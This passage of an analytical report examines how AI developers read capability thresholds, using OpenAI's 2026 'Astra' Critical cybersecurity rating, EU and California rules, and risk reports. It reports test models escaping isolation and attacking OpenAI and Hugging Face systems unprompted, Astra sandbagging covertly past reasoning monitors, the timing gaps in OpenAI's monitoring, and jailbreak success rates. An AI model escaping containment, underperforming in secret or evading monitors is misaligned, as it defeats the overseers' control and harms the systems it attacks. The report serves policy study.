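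*AI and Biological Risk* has the same problem. It gave late 2025 as the median date for AI that can help novices acquire and use biological weapons, which it equated with OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's ASL-3. By the time of the forecast, both companies had already applied the matching safeguards, but neither had established that a model could give novices this help. The forecast was late if it concerned the safeguards, and remains unscored if it concerned the ability. The paper also cites a forecasting site that gave only a 37% chance of Anthropic announcing that a system was ASL-3 by the end of the year. Perhaps the people betting there did not count applying the safeguards as a precaution as such an announcement.

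### Why most errors were underestimates

Todd compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. Todd found that superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead generally took six to 18 months.

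Todd's own formal forecasts date from August 2025, when Todd joined a forecasting panel. Three of the five were within Todd's stated range, and the two misses were both much too low:

- On FrontierMath, Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.
- On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd predicted 23% by the end of 2026. The best score was 53% a year before that.

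Both forecasts were higher than most of the panel's, but respondents to Epoch AI's survey predicted the end-of-2025 FrontierMath score almost exactly. A developer that consulted only superforecasters in 2025 would have expected much less progress than one that consulted the readers of an AI newsletter, so the choice of forecasters can matter as much as the method.

Todd blames many of the errors on uncertainty about which trend to extend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and nobody knew in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often chose a figure between the two trends. The faster pace continued. Suppose a series of models used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 20. A forecast of 15 points a year will be 7.5 points too low after 18 months, but only 1.25 points too low after three months. The choice of trend therefore matters less to a developer that looks only a few months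 ahead, at least when the ability improves as smoothly as the score.

The record favors acting early, since a developer that relied on typical forecasts would usually have prepared too late. But many of the errors share one cause, an acceleration in progress, and if progress slowed, the same forecasters could all be too high at once. Forecasters have also overestimated some things. Epoch AI's respondents were too high on software repairs, and they expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

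Forecasters can also correct a consistent error. Todd did so by the end of 2025 and reports more accurate forecasts since then. After such a correction, a developer should not keep raising forecasts merely because earlier ones were too low. The corrected forecasts may still be too high or too low.

### How much a wide forecast can justify

That uncertainty is large compared with the differences between ratings. Suppose a developer forecasts that its next model will score 60 on a test where 70 is dangerous. If the error matched one of the four in Epoch AI's comparison, the model would score 80, 73, 61 or 53, and two of those scores are above 70. A forecast for three months ahead should be more accurate than these, which covered a year, but Zero Energy shows that the next model can still be a surprise.

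A developer with that forecast has good reason to start building safeguards, which can be worthwhile even when the probability of danger is only about 2%. Survey respondents put the probability of a change in OpenAI's biology rating at 30%, which is 15 times as high. The change happened even though they thought it unlikely, but anyone relying on their estimate would still have prepared for it.

The same forecast gives the developer little basis for announcing that its next model will reach the threshold, because the announcement would be as likely to be wrong as right. A 50% chance that a model will be dangerous is still alarming, and if the developer publishes that probability instead, people can take precautions without mistaking it for a finding. Anthropic gave no probability when it declared its AI research threshold met, so nobody can score that forecast the way they can score the survey's.

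How much a bad forecast matters also depends on the danger. Barnett and Thiergart point out that if an ability that people could misuse appears unexpectedly, thorough tests may still catch it before release, and the developer can then withhold the model. That doesn't help if the danger is that the model will act on its own during training or internal use, so a developer may have to act on a forecast of that danger even when the forecast is poor.

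## When safeguards start under each reading

How a developer interprets a rating also determines when it starts building safeguards. The following invented timeline shows how many months can depend on that interpretation. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 100 points on some scale. The developer's newest model scores 60 today and its models gain 10 points a month, so they will reach 100 in month 4. The developer tests today and every two months after that, and it needs three months to build safeguards.

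If the developer waits until a test shows the ability, it sees scores of 60 today, 80 in month 2 and 100 in month 4. It starts work on safeguards in month 4 and finishes them in month 7, three months late.

Now suppose the developer acts as soon as it can't rule the ability out, and its test can be wrong by 25 points. The true level of today's model could be 85, which is still safe. In month 2 it could be 105, so the developer starts work then and finishes in month 5, one month late. A developer that correctly forecasts the growth and starts today finishes in month 3, with a month to spare.

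The forecast could also be wrong. If growth halves to 5 points a month, the danger doesn't arrive until month 8:

| The developer starts work when | Safeguards ready if models gain 10 points a month | Safeguards ready if models gain 5 points a month |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows 100 | Month 7, three months late | Month 11, three months late |
| A test can't rule out 100 | Month 5, one month late | Month 7, one month early |
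| It forecasts the danger today | Month 3, one month early | Month 3, five months early |

Because its forecast was wrong, the forecaster has safeguards in place five months before they are needed. It can reduce the waste by postponing the most expensive work when the month 2 test shows 70 instead of 80. A developer that waited for proof cannot recover the months it lost. If growth doubles instead, the danger arrives in month 2. The forecaster is then one month late, while a developer that waits for either kind of test result is three months late.

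### How large the margin has to be

An early-warning threshold can prevent this lateness if its margin covers the model's growth during both delays, the wait for the next test and the time to build safeguards. Here the margin has to be at least

growth rate × (time between tests + time to build safeguards) = 10 × (2 + 3) = 50 points.

The threshold should be 50, and today's model, at 60, has already passed it.

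A margin of 25 points would be enough if scores rose 5 points a month. If they rose 20 points a month, the margin would have to be 100 points, so the developer would have to start safeguards before its models scored any points.

The rule also explains why the rule-out developer was late. Its 25-point test error acts as a margin, but this is only half the margin it needs, and it exists only because the test is imprecise. If the developer reduced the error to 10 points, it would clear the model in month 2, because a score of 80 could then mean a true value of at most 90. It would start work in month 4 and finish in month 7. A developer using this reading should therefore add a margin deliberately, because otherwise better testing will delay its safeguards.

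### What holding back a release can protect

A developer whose safeguards are late can still keep the model from the public until the safeguards are ready. In the timeline, the developer that waited for proof would release in month 7 instead of month 4. For a threat that depends on customers, the late safeguards would then cause a three-month commercial delay rather than a safety failure.

During those three months, employees still use the model, testers give it tools, and a thief could copy its weights. Stopping training helps only if the developer does it early enough. Stopping in month 2 would hold the model at 80 until the safeguards were ready in month 5, but by month 4 the model would already be dangerous.

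OpenAI had an accident of this kind in July 2026. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company was testing models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards to see everything they could do. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

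OpenAI had not rated any model Critical at that point. It concluded from later tests that the safeguards it was already using for its customers at the time of the attack would have prevented it, but it had not applied them in its own laboratory.

Other developers had similar accidents. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that US Rep. Lieu's office reposted, Meta disclosed that a model in development had hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the model's internet access. A rule that applies only to releases could not have prevented any of these accidents.

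### From suspicion to rating in 25 days

Astra was a different model, and OpenAI says it played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity ability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It based this conclusion on several days of internal tests and on expert opinion, but published no scores.

The company acted on the suspicion at once. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, which included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, and encrypted model weights. It also began monitoring Astra wherever the model worked as an agent, including in training and tests, and stepped up attempts to break its own safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development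 until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required.

On August 18, OpenAI described a wider slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of work on Astra.

According to OpenAI, automated detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful AI investigators, which read the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to stop the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A model could therefore keep going for about an hour after its first suspicious act. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation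 needed to run the models it covers.

Some readers mistook the suspicion for a finding. Fortune (2026) reported on August 18 that OpenAI "had determined" that Astra presented a Critical risk. OpenAI wrote that day only that it had preliminary evidence that the model "may meet" the threshold, and didn't say it had reached that determination until two weeks later.

OpenAI made the finding on September 1, 25 days after it announced the suspicion. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra.

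### The evidence that Astra was Critical

A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) in many well-protected systems or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI warned that the score might be inflated because Astra's training data could have included information about the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different one and used it to break in.

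The company therefore built a new version with 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, while writing much less. During these attempts, it also found and used two zero-days OpenAI had not known about.

Other tests also showed a large step up from the previous model:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
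|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code, in up to four tries | 68.7% | 99.2% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Attack real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Complete a long attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

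The most direct evidence came from two attacks on widely used, well-protected software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools. They monitored the work for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the work.

In the browser test, Astra took 29 hours to find several previously unknown flaws and combine them to run commands outside the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that the browser they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to attack the public version. It succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system test, Astra started with an ordinary user account and gained full control of the machine in less than 12 hours.

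These results are much better evidence than a high quiz score because Astra performed a version of the dangerous task. But the threshold requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI's experts described two. Irregular saw Astra find zero-days in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

So OpenAI had to treat a browser and an operating system, together with the wider test results, as enough to count as "many". That was reasonable because the experts' two targets were quite different and the model beat both within days. A strict reader of the threshold could still have waited for more targets. The UK institute's later tests, in which Astra took over a hardened simulated network in every completed run, are closer to the threshold's second route.

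OpenAI used a weaker standard for biology in the same system card. It was "treating" Astra as High because the model exceeded the warning scores on three of four tests, and it said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The chapter's opening summary nevertheless says that Astra "reaches" both High in biology and Critical in cybersecurity, although only the cybersecurity rating was a finding.

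### Which steps the rating set off

The Critical rating was not responsible for everything OpenAI paused that summer. The company's statements of August 18 and September 1, read together, allow a rough division:

| Step | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| Stopping research runs in which advanced models could execute code or reach the internet | The Hugging Face attack |
| The two-week pause in training, including some of Astra's | The Hugging Face attack |
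| Holding back the largest training run until August 28 | The same pause, which OpenAI extended while it wrote stricter rules for training |
| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new controls | The suspicion of August 7 |
| Monitoring all use of Astra with tools | The suspicion of August 7 |
| Limiting the strongest hacking abilities to approved users | Announced with the finding of September 1 |
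| Watching for unauthorized actions by the model when customers use it | Announced with the finding of September 1 |

So the longest and most expensive pauses followed an accident. OpenAI wrote that it paused the training for two weeks after the attack to harden its systems. Two weeks before that statement, it had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. The statements are compatible if the earlier one refers to the whole package of changes, but the attack clearly prompted some of them.

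The finding that Astra was Critical seems to have prompted little of the work on its safeguards. OpenAI announced the last two steps in the table on September 1, but it had already been building and testing the safeguards for weeks. By the time it called Astra Critical, it could also say that the safeguards were good enough for release. If OpenAI had waited for the finding before starting this work, the release would probably have been delayed by several weeks, and Astra would have run inside the company with weaker controls throughout August.

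By this timeline, OpenAI acted on the rule-out reading and used a delay to cover the time it needed. This worked well for customers, who never had Astra without the new protections, but less well for limiting internal exposure. OpenAI's tests in early August detected an ability that Astra already had, and nobody outside the company can tell how long the model had been running with it. This matters because the targets in Sandbox Bench resemble software from OpenAI's own systems, and Astra broke into four of the five targets that execute code. OpenAI points out that further layers of protection surround such programs.

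### What the public got on September 3

OpenAI released Astra to the public but withheld its strongest hacking abilities. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers could use the model's full capabilities. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, its program for vetted defenders.

OpenAI asked Astra to write exploits that prove a flaw is real. Defenders use such exploits to decide what to fix first, and attackers use them to break in. Astra completed 2.4% of these requests with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. The Critical rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools and a level of access that most customers don't have.

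The safeguards therefore have to hold against people who try to get around them. OpenAI collected prompts that had tricked earlier models into helping with hacking. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Separate detectors also check what the model writes and can block it. Four outside companies attacked the whole system and found no trick that met OpenAI's standard for a serious one. OpenAI's own search found new tricks, which it says it has dealt with.

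A misbehaving model is harder to guard against than a malicious customer. OpenAI recreated the circumstances of the July attack by giving models very hard hacking tasks and leaving a tempting target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol pursued the target in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the release, the company added a caution to the system card that having no failures in such tests does not show that a model is reliable in other settings.

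Some of the monitoring also depends on reading Astra's written reasoning, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that this method has become less dependable. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught it less than 11% of the time. The same monitor almost always caught GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, it "would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

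Deliberate underperformance threatens every reading that depends on tests. Astra lowered its score by about 16 points when OpenAI told it to underperform. If the model in the invented timeline hid 16 points, the rule-out developer would see a score of 64 in month 2, conclude that the true score was at most 89, and clear the model. It would then start work on safeguards in month 4 and be three months late instead of one. OpenAI did not report that Astra underperforms unprompted, but the developer would need a larger margin for a model that might.

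### The Critical standard that OpenAI had not written

Version 2 of the *Preparedness Framework* has detailed guidance for models rated High, including examples of suitable safeguards in an appendix, but very little for models rated Critical. The main instruction for Critical models is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected "to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level with any model".

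OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework first, but it did not. This was not a broken commitment, since the company had stated only an expectation. Version 2 was still in force when OpenAI announced its suspicion on August 7. On August 18, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework, but the September 1 announcement of the Critical rating still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI had sixteen months to decide what a Critical model would require, and it was still deciding when it had one.

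OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 was also in force, but it would have been little help with Astra in August. OpenAI applies it to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks from a model getting around oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* was the main protection against an unreleased model.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what "reached" means. If a model reaches Critical when it gains the ability, Astra had probably done so by August 7, because the tests that month examined a model that already existed. OpenAI had published no Critical standard by then, and it paused only the work that fell short of its new controls. If a model reaches Critical only when the company makes a formal finding, Astra reached it on September 1. By then OpenAI had safeguards it considered sufficient, so the duty to halt never took effect.

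OpenAI wrote its new controls for one model in an emergency, so they are not the same as a standard. It can still fairly say that they served as the missing standard from August 7, since it applied them within a day of its suspicion. The framework requires OpenAI only to specify safeguards before development continues, although it must also put adequate ones in place. On September 1, OpenAI said safeguards at this level must "robustly prevent" attackers from misusing the model and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model itself. It reported the 91.5% refusal rate as evidence, without saying what rate would have been too low. An outsider can't use these aims to judge whether the next Critical model is ready.

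The same ambiguity would be harmless in a framework that specified its safeguards in advance. OpenAI would then have known on August 7 what to build, regardless of which day counted as crossing the threshold.

### Complaints and replies

Critics focused on the unfinished rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) said OpenAI had admitted that its safety rulebook was outdated and was rewriting all of it. OpenAI did not really dispute this, writing on August 18 that it needed "a broader approach" that extended beyond the current framework. Axios noted that most of the rulebook dated to 2023, when the critical levels were still hypothetical.

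A critic quoted by Fortune (2025) had made a similar complaint when version 2 appeared. He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was glad overall that the company had updated the document. The events of 2026 only partly support his accusation. OpenAI did delay Astra at considerable cost, so the framework had some effect, but the company chose the length of the delay and the test for ending it as it went along.

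OpenAI replied that it was raising its standards as its models improved, not simply responding to one embarrassing incident. Chief scientist Jakob Pachocki told reporters that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to improve safety and prepare for similar models elsewhere. The company also cited the two-week pause as evidence that it was "pacing" development. Fortune reported that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety concerns.

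The pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay, but weaker evidence that a threshold will cause one, because the July attack prompted the pause. The threshold itself led to steps that affected Astra and related work, and the model reached the public within a month.

Competition may limit how long any company will wait. OpenAI makes this argument, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of a company post. A laboratory that waits alone can fall behind its rivals, so OpenAI proposes common rules requiring every developer to show that it has adequate safeguards at each threshold before going further. That is stricter than version 2, which lifts the halt once safeguards are specified. The proposal leaves open where the thresholds would be and how a developer would pass.

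### What has taken the framework's place

OpenAI has since added rules that take effect without a rating. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The eventual goal is a safety case, which is a complete, evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable. The aviation and nuclear industries use safety cases of this kind. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this official.

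OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes the changes that followed. Advanced training now has no live internet connection. A model must pass a review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. This is much faster than the earlier monitoring, which could take an hour to lead to a pause, but the 35 seconds don't include the time before someone gives the order.

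These documents supplement the *Preparedness Framework* but are not a new version of it. In its system card for GPT-6.2, OpenAI still sorts its tests under High and Critical.

The change affects timing because a review that every model must pass does not depend on anyone noticing that a threshold is near. In the invented timeline, the developer would have to justify its safeguards today, at 60 points, and again before each new run. It would no longer lose two months between tests. It would still need to forecast how dangerous the model might become during the next run to say which safeguards are enough.

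### An earlier start in biology

OpenAI is already preparing this way for Critical ability in biology, which it believes Astra lacks. OpenAI says it has begun writing four detailed scenarios of how an expert might develop a new pathogen with a model's help. It also gathered 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists for two days to discuss them, and has a growing list of safeguards for future models.

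The company would have to apply the margin rule to know whether this is early enough, and its new tests show how hard that is. In one test, models predict how mutations change a human protein. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.30 and Astra scored 0.40, against a warning score of 0.60. If each new model gains another 0.10, the second model after Astra will reach the warning score, and a safeguard that takes longer to build than those two models won't be ready in time, even if work on it starts now.

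In another test, models predict which bat coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. The score rose only from 0.43 to 0.45. At that rate, reaching the warning score of 0.75 would take 15 more models. On a third test, about the shells of viruses used in gene therapy, Astra did no better than its predecessor. OpenAI set the first two warning scores after surveying 14 outside experts and said setting them was difficult. The growth rates differ too much for the rule to give one reliable margin, but the fastest is a good reason to have started safeguards.

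## What laws, outside reviewers and risk reports require a rating to say

OpenAI chose those warning scores, runs the tests and will decide what the results mean. Outsiders can challenge its decision only if they can tell whether it treated the threshold as a description of present abilities or a forecast of near-term risk. Developers now face relevant rules from both the European Union and California.

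### The European code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. In July 2025, the EU published a code of practice that developers can sign to show they meet these duties. Its safety rules are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, whose lead drafters assumed only five to 15 companies would need it. A company that signs must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, normally by the model's release.

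The framework must divide each serious risk into measurable tiers "defined in terms of model capabilities", and at least one tier must be beyond what the current model can do. The developer must also outline the safeguards each tier would require. OpenAI had not published a standard for a Critical model when it first suspected that Astra was one.

Up to this point, the code follows the present-ability reading. But before comparing a test result with a tier, a developer must add a safety margin, as on the early-warning reading, to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and "under-elicitation of model evaluations". The margin must also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. If users got each of Heron's predecessors to score about 5 points more than the developer's tests had shown, the developer should add at least 5 points to Heron's score. The code requires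 an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size.

As on the rule-out reading, the burden of proof is on the developer. It may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable, and it must give the AI Office "a detailed justification". It must also act on forecasts, because the same duty to fix the problem applies when risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable". In its framework, the developer must estimate when it will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain the assumptions behind it.

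The code thus covers all four readings by having the developer report the tier, the margin, the justification and the expected date separately, whereas a one-word rating combines them. If Anthropic had announced its expectation about AI research in this form, readers would have had a date or a probability to check.

Testers must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" and must give the model the tools that products built on it will have. This ties each result to a particular kind of attacker, but the developer chooses the attackers when it writes the scenarios.

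METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of a measurable tier, though METR does not present the sample as its own recommendation. A model reaches the sample tier for hacking if it can solve half of the challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Before developing such a model, the company must have strong security against theft of the weights. Even with a threshold this precise, whether a model reaches it depends on elicitation. In the UK institute's tests, a leading model could reliably complete 14-hour hacking tasks with a high token limit, well above the threshold, but only two-hour tasks with a low limit, which might put it below.

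The code also specifies when a developer must reopen its conclusions. Its report on a model must list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. Grounds for an update include new tools, more computation per task, and better testing methods, so the discovery that raised Heron's score in June would count. A developer can do less work on a model that is no more capable than a "safe reference model", but the reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment or have been on sale before the code. This seems to stop a company from clearing a series of models by comparing each with the one before.

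The AI Office normally gets the full report, but companies have to publish only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information. The lead drafters worried that the AI Office would struggle to use what it received. They wrote in 2025 that it was "nobody's job" there to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and recommended a safety unit of 100 people.

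### California's law

California requires safety frameworks but leaves their content to the developers. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train very large models. Under the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

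| | European code | California's law |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary way to meet the AI Act's duties | Compulsory for large developers |
| Meaning of thresholds | Measurable tiers based on capability | Up to the developer |
| Safety margin | Required, but with no set size | Not mentioned |
| Elicitation | Must match likely misusers | Not mentioned |
| Forecast of the next tier | Required | Not mentioned |
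| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary | The framework, and summaries of each new model's risk assessments |

An analysis by the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch". A developer can choose any of the four readings, and need not say which, as long as it follows its own framework. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

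The law also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. But a vague rating is hard to prove false. "We are treating this model as High" is true whenever the company does so, whatever the model can do. A company also takes on more legal risk by writing a precise rule than a loose one, because it is easier to show that the company broke a precise rule.

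In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI said California's law should go further. It had lobbied against the law the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might have made the request partly to hinder competitors.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About a month after California's AI safety law took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with High cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

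OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify the rule in GPT-5.3-Codex's system card by writing that the safeguards are necessary only when High cybersecurity ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI believed the model lacked that autonomy. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy organization Encode, wrote after reading the documents that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

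OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense as safety policy. A model that can't work alone for long is less able to carry out a plan of its own, so safeguards against rogue behavior matter less. But OpenAI used two standards of proof for the same model. In cybersecurity, OpenAI rated the model High because it could not rule out the ability. On autonomy, OpenAI cleared the model because it "did not demonstrate" the ability in proxy tests, and OpenAI's experts agreed. OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

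The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove that the model lacked long-range autonomy, especially since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that the new model could take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". That may fall short of what OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. Still, if OpenAI had applied the rule-out reading to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards. The version of the framework then in force set no High or Critical level for long-range autonomy, so neither side could cite a threshold that the model had or had not met.

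The California attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the possible violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and change it. If OpenAI had rewritten the clause before the release, the law would have required it only to publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days.

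### One OpenAI document for both sets of rules

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of the one it needs for the EU. The framework uses numbered tiers. Tier 2 in biology matches the High level, including the comparison with the tools available in 2021, and Tier 3 matches Critical. Tier 1 is for models that offer little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts.

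The definition of harm has changed, but the descriptions of the levels have not. In the *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. In the newer document, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage is enough, in line with California's law. If the levels were right for the larger disaster, some may be too high for the smaller one.

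OpenAI writes that it uses "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept a risk, and gives the example of treating models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had. It thus offers this practice as its answer to the European requirement for a margin. The European margin must cover later improvements as well as doubt about what a model can do today. OpenAI partly allows for these improvements by treating test results as a lower bound, but it gives no figure.

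The document has tiers for loss of control, which the *Preparedness Framework* covers only in part. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can do an expert's work on long, complex tasks and can reliably escape detection, including by monitors that read the model's reasoning. In Astra's September results, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning rarely caught it when OpenAI told it to underperform in secret. The High and Critical ratings that OpenAI announced for Astra covered only cybersecurity and biology, so readers could not tell from them how close Astra was to Tier 2. OpenAI describes most of its loss-of-control tiers and its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, although the European code requires developers to define measurable tiers for manipulation.

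OpenAI may also have narrowed what California can enforce by naming this document as its framework under the state's law. It keeps the *Preparedness Framework* for its own approach, including practices that go further than the law requires. If OpenAI breaks a rule that appears only there, it might not violate the legal duty to follow the framework it named, though a misleading statement about risk could still be illegal. Anthropic similarly calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary in version 3.4 and says it handles requirements such as California's in separate documents.

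### Risk reports

Because thresholds are hard to define, Anthropic has made less depend on them. In version 3.0 of its policy, it kept the thresholds but replaced its fixed safety levels for future models with a demand for "analysis and arguments making a strong case for safety". It has since described lists of controls for future models as "overly rigid".

The AI research threshold was especially hard to apply, and when Anthropic rewrote it in July 2026, the company admitted that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". Staff had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if AI was greatly speeding up research but other sources of progress were slowing, so that the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic decided that it would not, since progress might then continue at the same pace instead of accelerating.

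The policy now relies mainly on a risk report every three to six months. In the February 2026 edition, Anthropic set out to evaluate "the degree to which Anthropic's AI systems pose catastrophic risk". That is a question about how much risk there is, and it concerns the company's systems as a whole. For each threat, Anthropic's staff work through these steps:

1. They describe how the harm could happen.
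2. They present evidence of what the models can do and how they tend to behave.
3. They list the safeguards in place and discuss how well they work.
4. They estimate the risk that remains and say whether they think a threshold has been crossed.

Anthropic then explains whether the benefits justify the total risk.

Each report describes the situation on a stated date no more than 30 days before publication. It covers every released model, along with internal models that pose significantly greater risks than those in earlier reports. It must include any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic determines between reports that it has an internal model with significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next report must also review changes since the last one, including safeguards that did not work as described.

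The August report shows why this can be more informative than a rating. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed an internal model it had no plans to release. It also disclosed that its filters for blocking help with biological weapons had not run on some contractors' conversations from the filters' introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. Throughout that period, Anthropic publicly maintained that its strongest models had ASL-3 protections. Readers could learn from the rating which protections the company had chosen, but not that some conversations lacked them.

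Anthropic raised its assessment of chemical and biological risk because of the gap, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary for security specialists. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong to be skeptical of such reports, because Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to. He added that this assumed the company was not leaving out the worst. Anthropic's report is 186 pages long, so most people will still rely on the rating or a headline.

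Outside reviewers can check some things that readers can't. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerns the February report, drew on a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. Anthropic had also answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. Under the current policy, reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, as METR did in November over the AI research threshold. But a full review is required only when a report covers a model past that threshold and has significant redactions, or when the trust that oversees Anthropic asks for one.

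### How safety cases differ

The safety cases that OpenAI wants for training are also arguments about risk, but a developer would have to make them before starting a training run. Suppose Heron's developer publishes risk reports in February and August and plans a training run for March. It would have to show in March that the run was acceptably safe, which would require forecasting what Heron might learn by the end of the run. In the August report, the developer could then compare that forecast with what happened.

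| | Rating | Risk report | Safety case for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Usually one model | All the developer's main models | One training run |
| Timing | Usually before release | Every three to six months | Before the run continues |
| Main question | Has the model reached a level? | How much risk remains? | Is it safe enough to go ahead? |

A safety case can delay a training run, while a risk report mostly describes risks the company has already taken. However, Anthropic has published two risk reports, while in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI was still working out its rules for safety cases. In both systems, the company that wants to proceed also judges the argument. Anthropic thinks it would be best if third parties decided which arguments are adequate.

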